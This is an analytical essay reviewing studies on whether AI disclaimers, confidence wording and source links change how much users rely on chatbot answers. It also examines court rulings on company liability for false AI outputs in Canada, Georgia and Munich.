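The 31 percent is uncertain too, because the survey included an example of a hallucination, and some people seem to have lost trust while taking it. "Damn, now I have even less trust," one wrote, after realizing that ChatGPT had summarized a lot of texts for them. ChatGPT had carried a warning for about two years by then, but a single concrete example apparently lowered their trust when the warning had not. A proper test would show one group an example and another group the usual warning.

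Ryser and colleagues conclude that people calibrate their trust instead of losing it altogether. Their respondents describe doing this, including one who reports trusting ChatGPT completely when a mistake wouldn't matter and 70 to 80 percent when the answer has to be right. But the survey didn't measure how often the answers they trusted were right. Someone who trusts the model's answers 70 percent in a field where it is right half the time still trusts it too much.

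The answers about checking deserve similar caution. In the survey, 38 percent said they always verify the model's answers, 51 percent said they do so selectively and 11 percent said they never do. The paper also cites a 2025 EY survey in which only 27 percent of users in Germany regularly checked AI content. The researchers recruited respondents through their university, LinkedIn and email, so the sample was probably more careful than average. Some respondents also contradicted themselves, claiming to check everything while accepting summaries unread. When asked what would help, 20 percent suggested that models cite their sources and 16 percent wanted clearer warnings.

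### Do people stop noticing?

None of these experiments tested whether people stop noticing a warning they see every day. Both Toronto papers caution that the effect of disclaimers may wear off, as in alarm fatigue, where hospital staff who hear too many false alarms learn to ignore them. The LSAT participants saw the disclaimer four times in about ten minutes. Nahar's participants saw theirs 18 times, in random order, so comparing the first few answers with the last few would be an easy first check. A proper test would involve following people for weeks, planting occasional errors, and checking whether they catch fewer over time.

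Habituation also makes the existing results harder to interpret. By the time of the later experiments, many participants in the groups shown no warning had presumably already seen ChatGPT's own warning many times at home, so these experiments measure the effect of one more reminder. When the reminder has no effect, people may have stopped reading it, or they may have already absorbed the message. The second explanation seems to fit Kıyak's medical students better, since they rarely took ChatGPT's advice.

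*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, August 2026), an exploratory study, claims to have found evidence of habituation. It also claims that some people trust a system more because they take a disclaimer as a sign of honesty. In the study, 52 people gave 378 ratings of short passages on finance, medicine and AI. Each passage had either no disclaimer or one placed in a banner at the top, in bold at the end, or in ordinary type at the end. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much the disclaimer had influenced them, and its placement had no significant effect.

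The evidence for habituation is that, for the AI passages, participants rated the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.11 with the banner and 3.12 with no disclaimer. A difference of 0.01 in a sample this small is meaningless, and Todkar lists repeated exposure as a subject for future work. The question also evidently didn't measure what it was supposed to, because people who saw no disclaimer still reported that it had a moderate influence on them.

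The idea that a disclaimer can sound honest is based on participants' written comments. One participant felt more confident because the AI seemed aware of its limits. The idea is plausible, since people often trust someone more for admitting a weakness. An experimenter could test it by asking people who did and did not see the disclaimer how honest the chatbot seems, then checking whether those who find it more honest also follow more of its wrong answers.

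## Experiments on uncertainty shown for each answer

A chatbot can also warn users about individual answers. It might begin an uncertain answer with "I'm not sure", link to the pages it drew on, or add a note that it often gets this kind of question wrong. Unlike a fixed notice, such a signal could help people who know nothing about the subject, because it would show them which answers to doubt. This only works if the signal appears mostly on wrong answers and people act on it.

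### The gap between the model's confidence and the user's

Language models assign a probability to each possible next word, which provides a measure of their uncertainty. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this uncertainty reaches the user.

The researchers gave multiple-choice exam questions to GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2. For each question, they took the model's probabilities for the letters A, B, C and D, scaled them to add up to one, and used the highest as the model's confidence. For trivia questions with short answers, they asked a small version of GPT-4o whether its own answer was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence.

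The researchers then had the model explain its answer. They showed the question and the explanation, but not the probability, to 301 people in the United States. Each person saw 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

A small invented example shows how the paper compares the two kinds of confidence. Suppose a model answers 20 questions. It is 90 percent confident in ten of its answers, and nine of those are right. It is 40 percent confident in the other ten, and four of those are right. All 20 explanations sound equally assured, so a user gives every answer an 80 percent chance. In fact 13 of the 20 are right, or 65 percent. The calibration error is the average distance between confidence and accuracy, after sorting the answers into groups by confidence:

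model: 10/20 × |0.90 − 0.90| + 10/20 × |0.40 − 0.40| = 0

user: |0.80 − 0.65| = 0.15

The user is too confident overall and can't tell which answers to doubt. The paper measures the second problem by how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The model scores 0.77 and the user scores 0.5, which is no better than chance.

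Now suppose the model begins its ten low-confidence answers with "I'm not sure". The user lowers the estimate for those to 55 percent and raises the estimate for the other ten to 85 percent. The user's calibration error falls to 10/20 × 0.05 + 10/20 × 0.15 = 0.10, and the user can tell right answers from wrong ones as well as the model can.

The real results looked much like this.

| Measure | Source of the answers | Model's own confidence | Users, ordinary explanations | Users, wording matched to confidence |
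|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (lower is better) | GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| Calibration error | PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| Calibration error | GPT-4o, small version | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| Telling right from wrong (0.5 is chance) | GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| Telling right from wrong | PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| Telling right from wrong | GPT-4o, small version | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

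On the exam questions, users' estimates of the models' accuracy were off by 26 to 29 percentage points on average, mostly because they were too high. The questions were harder than usual because the researchers had chosen many that the models were unsure about. With an ordinary mix of questions, users would probably have overestimated the models by less.

Longer explanations made the overconfidence worse. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]" had about nine. People were more confident when they read more text, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that models write persuasive explanations because the people who rate answers in training prefer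 long, detailed ones. They also suggest that once a model has produced an answer, it may continue with whatever text best fits that answer.

The last column of the table needs some caution, because no participant used a chatbot that matched its wording to its confidence. People saw a balanced mix of "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure", whatever the model's confidence. The researchers afterward kept only the ratings in which the wording fit the confidence. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" fit if the model's confidence was 65 percent or less, and "sure" fit if it was above 75 percent. The researchers chose these cutoffs because they gave the best results on the same data. With these cutoffs, the gap between the user's calibration error and the model's shrank from 0.160 to 0.046, about 70 percent. The average reduction across all the cutoffs they tried was only about 40 percent.

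Judging the model better also didn't help participants find better answers. On the exam questions, they chose their own answer after rating the model's, and 82 percent of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model was right on 39 percent of those questions. Matching the wording to the model's confidence didn't change their accuracy.

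A model's stated reason for doubt can evidently be a hallucination too. To produce the doubtful explanations, the researchers told the model to explain why it wasn't sure, whatever its actual confidence. When asked about two carts that collide and stick together, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that they have the same velocity, but then explained its doubt by suggesting that the carts might be moving in different directions.

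All three models are now old, so their calibration is a poor guide to how well current models are calibrated. The findings about users should stay relevant longer, because newer models' explanations are presumably at least as fluent.

### First-person and impersonal doubt in medical search

In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), researchers asked 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them consult any source they liked. Most participants also saw answers attributed to "AI System A", a fictional search engine. The answers actually came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, collected in July 2023, and half were wrong.

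One group saw unaltered answers. Another saw answers half of which began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". A third group saw impersonal phrases instead, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose at random which answers began with these phrases, so those answers were no more likely to be wrong than the rest.

| Group | Participants | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
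|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 114 | 77.9% | 64.7% | 74.2% |
| AI, no doubt expressed | 104 | 88.5% | 33.0% | 63.9% |
| AI, first-person doubt | 92 | 90.2% | 47.8% | 72.8% |
| AI, impersonal doubt | 94 | 88.7% | 40.1% | 67.9% |

(These are estimates from separate statistical models, so the last column isn't an average of the two before it.)

People's overall accuracy rose significantly when the AI expressed doubt in the first person. The improvement came from questions the AI got wrong, although people still did worse on those than people who had no AI. Impersonal doubt had a smaller effect, which was not significant. Kim and colleagues conclude that the precise wording of the doubt matters.

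That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two groups that saw expressions of uncertainty. Within each group, the impersonal wording had the larger effect on the answers that carried it. Agreement with the AI fell from 84.7 to 70.9 percent with the impersonal wording and from 79.5 to 73.4 percent with the first-person wording, and the second drop wasn't significant.

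The first-person wording may instead have made people warier of the whole system. When the AI gave a wrong answer without expressing uncertainty, the first-person group still answered 44 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 33 percent for both the impersonal group and the group shown no uncertainty. Participants' comments fit this explanation. When asked why the AI expressed uncertainty, 21 percent of the first-person group blamed the AI's limitations, compared with 7 percent of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question.

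Expressing doubt can also make people less likely to accept right answers. When the AI was right, impersonal doubt lowered the share of people who answered correctly from 94.8 to 83.1 percent, and first-person doubt lowered it from 92.9 to 89.2 percent. When the AI was wrong, impersonal doubt raised the share from 32.8 to 48.0 percent, and first-person doubt raised it from 43.6 to 52.0 percent. The gains outweighed the losses in the experiment because the AI was wrong half the time. If an AI were right 95 percent of the time and people responded in the same way, impersonal doubt placed at random would lower their accuracy on the answers that carried it from about 92 to 81 percent, and first-person doubt would lower it from about 90 to 87 percent.

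Showing doubt only on wrong answers would avoid this problem. But it would raise overall accuracy by less than one percentage point, because so few answers are wrong and people would still accept about half of those. Even that small gain may be well worth having in medicine, where a single wrong answer can do a lot of harm.

The experiment also suggests a commercial reason to leave out expressions of doubt. First-person doubt lowered people's desire to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, though it didn't significantly change how competent or honest they thought the system was. One participant found the AI "very non-committal in its answers". Impersonal doubt had no such effect on people's desire to use the system. A few participants thought the AI expressed doubt to avoid blame or "to appear more human", and people who believe this have little reason to check the answer.

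### Explanations, links and contradictions

Links to sources let users judge an answer themselves, without requiring the model to judge it. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first watched 16 people think aloud as they used ChatGPT. They noticed that people's reliance depended on the explanation, whether it contradicted itself, and the links.

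They then tested these features on 308 people. Each person answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, with help from an invented AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. When answers came with neither, people accepted Theta's wrong answers more often than its right ones, probably because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.

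The first two columns of figures come from the paper. The other two apply those rates to an AI that is right half the time, as in the experiment, and to one that is right 90 percent of the time.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | User correct, if the AI is right 50% of the time | User correct, if the AI is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
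| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether it was right or wrong. Links made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, as a disclosure should. Links alone gave the best overall result, but only because Theta was so unreliable. When an AI is right more than about 57 percent of the time, people do better with both links and explanations, because explanations lead them to accept more of the right answers.

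The links helped people catch wrong answers, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When answers had links, people who clicked caught 37 percent of the wrong ones, compared with 24 percent for people who didn't. Some of that difference is probably due to the kind of person who clicks.

When the AI's answer was wrong and had no explanation, adding links also raised people's confidence in their final answer, from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. Several participants wrote that an answer seemed more credible simply because it had sources. Kim and colleagues used links that were real, relevant and mostly accurate, and they warn that bad links could make things worse. Oumi's test of Google's AI Overviews showed that this worry is realistic.

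Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations happened to contradict themselves. Theta's answer about South America was that more than two-thirds of the population lives in Brazil, but the explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People accepted 69.7 percent of wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3 percent of those with consistent ones. The difference may partly reflect the three questions involved rather than the contradictions. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find such contradictions and highlight them. That seems promising, because people usually missed or ignored them, even though they could have caught them from the explanation alone.

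### Telling people where a system fails

A developer that knows its system is bad at a certain kind of task can warn users whenever that task comes up. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested such warnings on 225 people, though not with a chatbot.

Participants sorted hotel reviews into real and fake, labeled satellite images, or identified birds. For each task, one group worked alone, another saw an AI's suggestions, and a third saw the suggestions plus a warning about the kinds of items the AI often got wrong. For example, participants might read that the AI confused two types of bird 80 percent of the time. The researchers made up the suggestions so that they were right for 95 percent of ordinary items but only 40 or 20 percent of the items the warnings covered.

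On the reviews and the birds, people with the AI and the warnings were significantly more accurate than people working alone. On the satellite images, people working alone were already right about 90 percent of the time, which left little room for improvement. Adding the warnings to the AI did not significantly improve people's overall accuracy in any of the three tasks, so the review by Blanchard and colleagues is too generous in crediting the warnings with helping people in all three.

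The warnings clearly helped people catch errors in only one case, which involved two similar woodpecker species. People working alone could tell the two apart, but people who saw the AI's suggestions without a warning did worse, apparently because they deferred to it. Adding the warning removed that harm. Warnings didn't significantly improve accuracy on short reviews or reviews with many exclamation marks. People are bad at spotting fake reviews (they were right 56 percent of the time on their own), so learning that the AI was probably wrong didn't help them much.

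Much of the improvement came from items without a warning, where people seemed more willing to follow the AI. Warnings on specific answers have this advantage over a general warning because they can reassure people about the other answers. They could also mislead users if the developer doesn't know about a weakness, because users may take a missing warning as a sign that the answer is safe. The warnings didn't significantly change how much people said they trusted the AI, so a survey of trust would not have detected the effect.

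The main difficulty with chatbots is identifying their weak areas. Cabrera and colleagues knew the error rate for each kind of item in their three tasks because they had set it. A chatbot developer has to find weak areas across almost any question a user could ask, and those areas can change with every new model.

### Who decides to check

In all of these experiments, users still have to act on the signal. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne tracked who did in *The Decision to Verify* (May 2026). They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot built on GPT-4.1, which answered three questions correctly and three incorrectly. People could check the answers however they liked, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

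To check the chatbot's answers, 82 of the 199 people visited a website other than an AI tool on all six questions, and 63 did so on none. Whether an answer was right made no detectable difference to whether someone checked it (p = 0.92). In the researchers' statistical model, a person whose trust in chatbots was one standard deviation higher had about one-fifteenth the odds of visiting such a website. People also checked more when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but this effect was much smaller than that of trust.

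The researchers describe this as the effect of prior trust, but they measured trust after the task. Someone who had just found three errors in the chatbot's answers might well report less trust than they started with, so some of the effect could be due to checking changing trust. The researchers asked about trust in chatbots in general, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

Visiting a larger number of ordinary websites didn't make people more accurate, which may be due to the choice of questions. The researchers picked topics on which sources conflict and took the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results, so a quick search could easily turn up the same error. People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, though the researchers didn't record the answers those tools gave.

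The chatbot's answers in the study didn't express doubt, so people had little indication of which ones to check. A good signal of uncertainty might have made their checking more selective. But the 63 people who never visited an ordinary website may not respond to a signal that requires them to visit one. Only 1 percent of the ordinary web pages that people visited were ones the chatbot had linked to.

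People also agreed more often with the chatbot's wrong answers when it used a warm style, with emojis and phrases such as "Amazing question!" Only seven people mentioned its warmth when explaining how they decided whether to trust it. A developer who adds honest expressions of doubt could therefore partly cancel their effect by also giving the chatbot a friendly tone.

### How well current models rate their own answers

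If a model's stated confidence is as high for its wrong answers as for its right ones, showing that confidence will mislead people. The simplest test is to ask a model how confident it is in each answer, as a percentage, then compare the percentages with how often the answers are right.

In July 2026, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, did this for 15 models with 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some required arithmetic or spatial reasoning. Others were nearly impossible to answer from memory, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book, or the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The benchmark uses the Brier score, the average of

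(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that gives an answer 90 percent scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower is better. Guessing at random among four options and honestly stating 25 percent scores 0.1875 on average.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best score, 0.103. A volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than an honest random guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, with 0.367. It was one of the newest Google models in the test, so newer models aren't always better calibrated.

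ffrench-Constant and colleagues emphasize that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. Its Brier score is the same as Claude's to three decimal places, though, so this particular contrast is thin. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, since a model that is always right and always certain scores zero. Their chart of stated confidence against accuracy is more informative on this point. It shows that Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. A user who took its doubts at face value would have rejected too many right answers.

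Newer models differ just as much. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, an audit from September 2026, reports that Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on clean material and mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried. GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence averaged about 98 percent, but it was right about 82 percent of the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol's results show why overconfidence is hard to fix afterward. When the evidence was buried, the model gave 118 of its 123 answers a confidence of 90 percent or more, and about 22 of those were wrong. Of the five answers with lower confidence, four were wrong. Low confidence therefore usually indicated an error, but a product that flagged every answer below 90 percent would have caught only 4 of about 26 errors. If OpenAI corrected the numbers by displaying "82 percent" whenever the model states 98, nearly every answer would carry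 the same figure, and the display would only warn users about errors in general.

The overconfidence can be far greater on harder problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it estimated it had at least a 50 percent chance of settling. They removed problems that were already solved or badly stated, which left 87. The model's average estimate for these was 61.7 percent, but it settled nine, or 10.3 percent. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50 percent every time.

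This result probably exaggerates the problem. The model chose the conjectures itself, and it was most likely to include those whose difficulty it underestimated. Predicting whether it can find a proof is also different from judging an answer it has already given. Still, the estimates contained useful information. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it gave 75 percent or more, and only 5 of the other 70. A mathematician could reasonably use the estimates to choose which problem to try first, but not to predict whether the attempt would succeed.

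Small models are worse at stating their confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) notes that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether or not they are right. It also notes that the probabilities inside a model separate right answers from wrong ones substantially better than the confidence it states in words. Steyvers and his co-authors used such internal probabilities. Outsiders often can't see them in commercial models, but the developers can, so developers don't have to rely on the confidence a model states.

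### What products show

In January 2025, ChatGPT and similar tools didn't automatically indicate how confident they were in an answer, according to UC Irvine (2025), Steyvers's university. It is unclear whether any major chatbot has since begun to do so by default. Models sometimes write "I'm not sure" unprompted, and some now abstain more often, but users can't tell whether the model was confident in an answer that lacks such a phrase.

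Source links are much more widespread than confidence levels, and by early 2025 ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Copilot in Bing all provided them. Links are easier for a company to add because they make an answer look more credible and leave the user to judge it. A confidence level would expose the company to complaints whenever an answer marked "sure" was wrong, and the usual tests don't reward a model for expressing doubt.

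Companies with hundreds of millions of users could settle much of this quickly by showing a random share of users an expression of doubt based on the model's internal probabilities. They could then compare how often users with and without it open a link, ask a follow-up question or correct the answer. Academic researchers have had to use invented search engines and fixed sets of answers, half of which were wrong, so it is hard to predict from their results what people would do with a current model that is usually right.

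## Whether a warning protects the company in law

A warning that changes nobody's behavior can still be useful to the company that gave it, if a court decides that users should have heeded it. In three decisions between 2024 and 2026, a company defended a false answer by pointing to something the user knew or could have checked. The argument failed in Canada and Germany and succeeded in the US state of Georgia. (Courts have also punished lawyers for filing invented citations, but those cases were about the user's conduct.)

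### Air Canada's refund rule

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, the airline's discount for people traveling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already traveled could apply for the discount "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". But Air Canada didn't accept applications after the trip. The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct rule.

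Moffatt bought tickets there and back, applied for the discount within a week, and spent months emailing the airline. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out the link. Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

Moffatt sued for negligent misrepresentation. That required showing that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this reliance caused a loss. A warning mainly affects whether the reliance was reasonable.

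The Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) doesn't mention any warning that the chatbot could be wrong. The closest thing it describes is the chatbot's link to the airline's "Bereavement travel" page. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that Air Canada hadn't explained why that page was "inherently more trustworthy than its chatbot", or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

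Air Canada also argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. (His arithmetic seems to contain two $10 slips, both in the airline's favor. By his own figures for each ticket, the difference was $670.88.)

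The chatbot in *Moffatt* may not have been a language model, though people often cite the case as a ruling on AI hallucination. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and Moffatt used it 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It could have been repeating a badly written airline script. Rivers's reasoning would apply either way, since he saw no difference between a chatbot and a static page.

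The decision also leaves open whether a disclaimer would have protected Air Canada. The airline tried to rely on its tariff, the contract terms for its flights, but never gave the tribunal the relevant pages. So Rivers didn't have to decide whether a clause like Microsoft's "entertainment purposes only" could defeat such a claim. A warning beside the chat box to confirm fare rules before booking would have made Moffatt's reliance look less reasonable. But Air Canada would still have had to explain why it offered a chatbot to answer questions about fares if customers couldn't rely on the answers.

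### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023 a journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize the complaint in a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun rights group. The summary falsely said that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host, of fraud and embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason of the Superior Court of Gwinnett County ruled for OpenAI without a trial, according to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*.

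Cason gave three separate reasons, and ChatGPT's warnings were central to only one of them. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that under Georgia law, a statement is defamatory only if people could reasonably understand it as describing "actual facts" about the plaintiff. Cason found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have understood the summary that way.

Riehl had unusually good reasons for doubt. ChatGPT had responded that it couldn't access the internet or open his link to the complaint, and that it had no information about the period in which the complaint was filed, according to *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (Dori, 2025). He had also seen OpenAI's general disclaimers and knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce "flat-out fictional responses". He realized within 90 minutes that the accusation was false,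 according to Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*.

These reasons aren't equally strong. When ChatGPT responds that it can't open a document, the user has an obvious reason to doubt its summary of that document, while a notice that ChatGPT sometimes makes mistakes applies equally to correct summaries. Cason considered both warnings together with Riehl's experience, so her ruling doesn't establish that the general notice alone would have been enough.

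The think tank AEI argues that the ruling encourages AI companies to be open about their products' problems. It probably does encourage them to publish warnings. But it gives them less reason to make those warnings effective, because the legal test concerns what a reasonable reader would believe, and Nahar's experiment suggests that real readers may believe much more.

That gap didn't matter for Riehl, who checked. It would have mattered if a thousand people had received the same accusation with the same notice and most had believed it. If a court had then held that the notice alone kept the accusation from being a statement of fact, Walters would have had no claim, even though he would have been harmed and couldn't control whether anyone read the notice.

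Cason's other reasons had less to do with what Riehl believed. She found that Walters couldn't show fault. To prove negligence, he needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done to prevent the error, and he offered none. OpenAI presented evidence that it led the industry in trying to reduce such errors. A company can lead its industry without taking reasonable care, since every company's models hallucinate, but Walters had the burden of proving that OpenAI had been negligent.

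Cason also found that he was a public figure, as OpenAI had argued in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024). He therefore faced the higher standard of "actual malice", which required him to prove that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the risk that it was. He had no evidence of that either.

According to OpenAI's law firm, Gibson Dunn, Cason's last reason was that Walters couldn't recover any damages. He would therefore have lost even if she had given the warnings no weight in deciding what the summary meant. But the warnings were also part of the argument about fault, since the firm says it presented OpenAI's efforts to warn users as evidence that the company had been careful.

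### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

On 20 January 2026, someone searched Google for the German publisher Verlagshaus24 and *Betrugsmasche* ("scam"), a word that Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began "Yes, Verlagshaus24 (GeraMont Verlag) is known for dubious business practices". The disputed overviews accused the publisher of luring customers into subscription traps, demanding payment from people who had already paid, and changing its name to avoid identification.

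Google's system had confused the publisher and its subsidiary with unrelated companies. An affidavit from the German publishers' and booksellers' association confirmed there was no connection, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. The first source Google cited was a law firm's article that didn't mention either plaintiff.

The publishers' lawyer complained on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and directed the lawyer to an online form. The lawyer resubmitted the complaint there, but a search on 10 February still produced similar text. Two weeks later Google asked for more information. By the time the case was decided, Google was showing different overviews, including text that warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

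Users saw the heading "Overview with AI", links to sources, and a three-dot icon that opened a box with further explanation. Google argued that the links made clear that the information came from other websites. It wanted the court to treat the overview like ordinary search results. Under German law, search engines usually have to act on those only after someone notifies them of an obvious violation. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, justified this rule in 2018 on the grounds that nobody could use the internet without search engines and that a search engine can't investigate every page it lists.

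In its *Final Judgment* (2026), dated 28 May, Munich Regional Court I refused to extend that protection to AI Overviews. It held that the overview was Google's own statement, above all because it made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages, but also because it answered the query with "Yes", organized the accusations under its own headings and advised readers what to do. The court added that people can find their way around the internet without AI Overviews, and that Google can check an overview against its sources.

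They were also concerned that the publishers would otherwise have nobody to sue, because the linked websites had never made the accusations. If Google had to remove only obvious falsehoods, a victim whose case required careful investigation would have no remedy.

At the hearing, Google's lawyers argued that users know they shouldn't blindly trust AI-generated information and can check it by following the links. The judges accepted that this might be true, but held that a speaker is still liable for a false statement even if readers could disprove it with more research. They compared the overview to a magazine's front page. German courts recognize that many people read only the front page, so a publisher can be liable for a self-contained false headline even if the article inside corrects it. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if users had to check every link.

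The ruling is less clear about what an explicit warning could achieve. The judges noted that the overview made no reference to "any unreliability of the content". Google does put "AI responses may include mistakes" under some overviews, but the judges don't mention this line when they discuss checking. A prominent warning at the top would address only one of their points, because readers could still take the accusation at face value and Google would still have written it.

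The publishers won an injunction, an order to stop, and did not seek damages. They didn't have to prove that Google was at fault, because fault is irrelevant to this kind of liability (LG München I, 2026, official German text). Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation and must pay 80 percent of the court costs.

The publishers lost on two points. The judges didn't consider an alleged link to a debt collector damaging enough to make Google prove it was true, so the publishers had to prove it false, and they hadn't. The other statement, that the publishers sold subscriptions and collected payments unethically, didn't appear in either overview.

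### The appeal and the other German cases

Google said in June that it disagreed with the ruling and planned to appeal (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). It said the case concerned "specific and narrow" errors rather than how AI Overviews work in general. In a statement added to *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (The Decoder, 2026), Google said the decision wasn't final and repeated that people can "dig deeper and verify". No ruling on an appeal had been reported as of early December 2026.

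Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court reached a different result in a trademark case. A perfume company objected to AI Overviews that named its brands and linked to sellers of cheaper "scent twins". The judges held that Google wasn't using the trademarks to advertise anything of its own. They thought a reasonable user would recognize the text as a summary of other websites.

Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) argues that the Berlin and Munich courts view AI search in markedly different ways, and that Berlin's view is closer to how the technology works. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) says the decisions don't necessarily conflict, because the Berlin overview largely repeated what the search results contained and linked each statement to its source. I think SKW Schwarz is closer to the truth, since the Munich judges relied above all on claims that had no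 source. But the Berlin court does seem to assume that users understand Google is passing on other people's information, while the Munich court seems to assume that they read the answer and look no further.

Two other German courts considered similar cases in September 2025. A Frankfurt court accepted that Google could in principle be liable for a false AI Overview, but dismissed a surgeon's case because the overview wasn't false. A Hamburg court applied personality rights, which protect reputation, to a chatbot's fabrication. In May 2026 a higher court in Hamm reached a similar result under unfair-competition law and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, according to Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*. An appeal could produce the first guidance from Germany's highest civil court.

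### Why the outcomes differ

| | Moffatt v. Air Canada | Walters v. OpenAI | Munich publishers v. Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | Customers can claim the discount after traveling | A lawsuit accuses Walters of embezzlement | The publisher runs scams |
| What the user had to go on | A link to the correct rule | General disclaimers, and warnings about this request | An AI heading and links to sources |
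| Who was harmed | The user | A third party | Third parties |
| Whether anyone believed it | Yes, and bought tickets | The only known reader soon found it was false | The court considered how a reasonable reader would understand it |
| Type of claim | Damages for negligent misrepresentation | Damages for defamation | Injunction to protect business reputation |
| Result | Air Canada paid | OpenAI won | Google must stop, subject to appeal |

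A warning helps a company most when a user sues. Moffatt had to show reasonable reliance, so a clear notice could have weakened the claim. A customer may also have accepted contract terms. Walters and the German publishers did not accept any terms by being the subject of someone else's query, so a warning could affect their claims only by changing how readers understood the accusation.

The Georgia court could examine one reader, Riehl, whose conversation was on record. Riehl had received specific warnings and didn't believe the accusation for long. The Munich judges had no such reader to examine. They considered how a reasonable member of the public would read the text, which anyone who typed the same words could have seen.

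The type of claim probably mattered at least as much as the warnings. Walters wanted compensation, so he had to prove fault, and he could not recover damages. The publishers wanted Google to stop, which required neither fault nor damages. Google also had to prove that the most damaging factual claims were true, while Walters had to supply the evidence against OpenAI.

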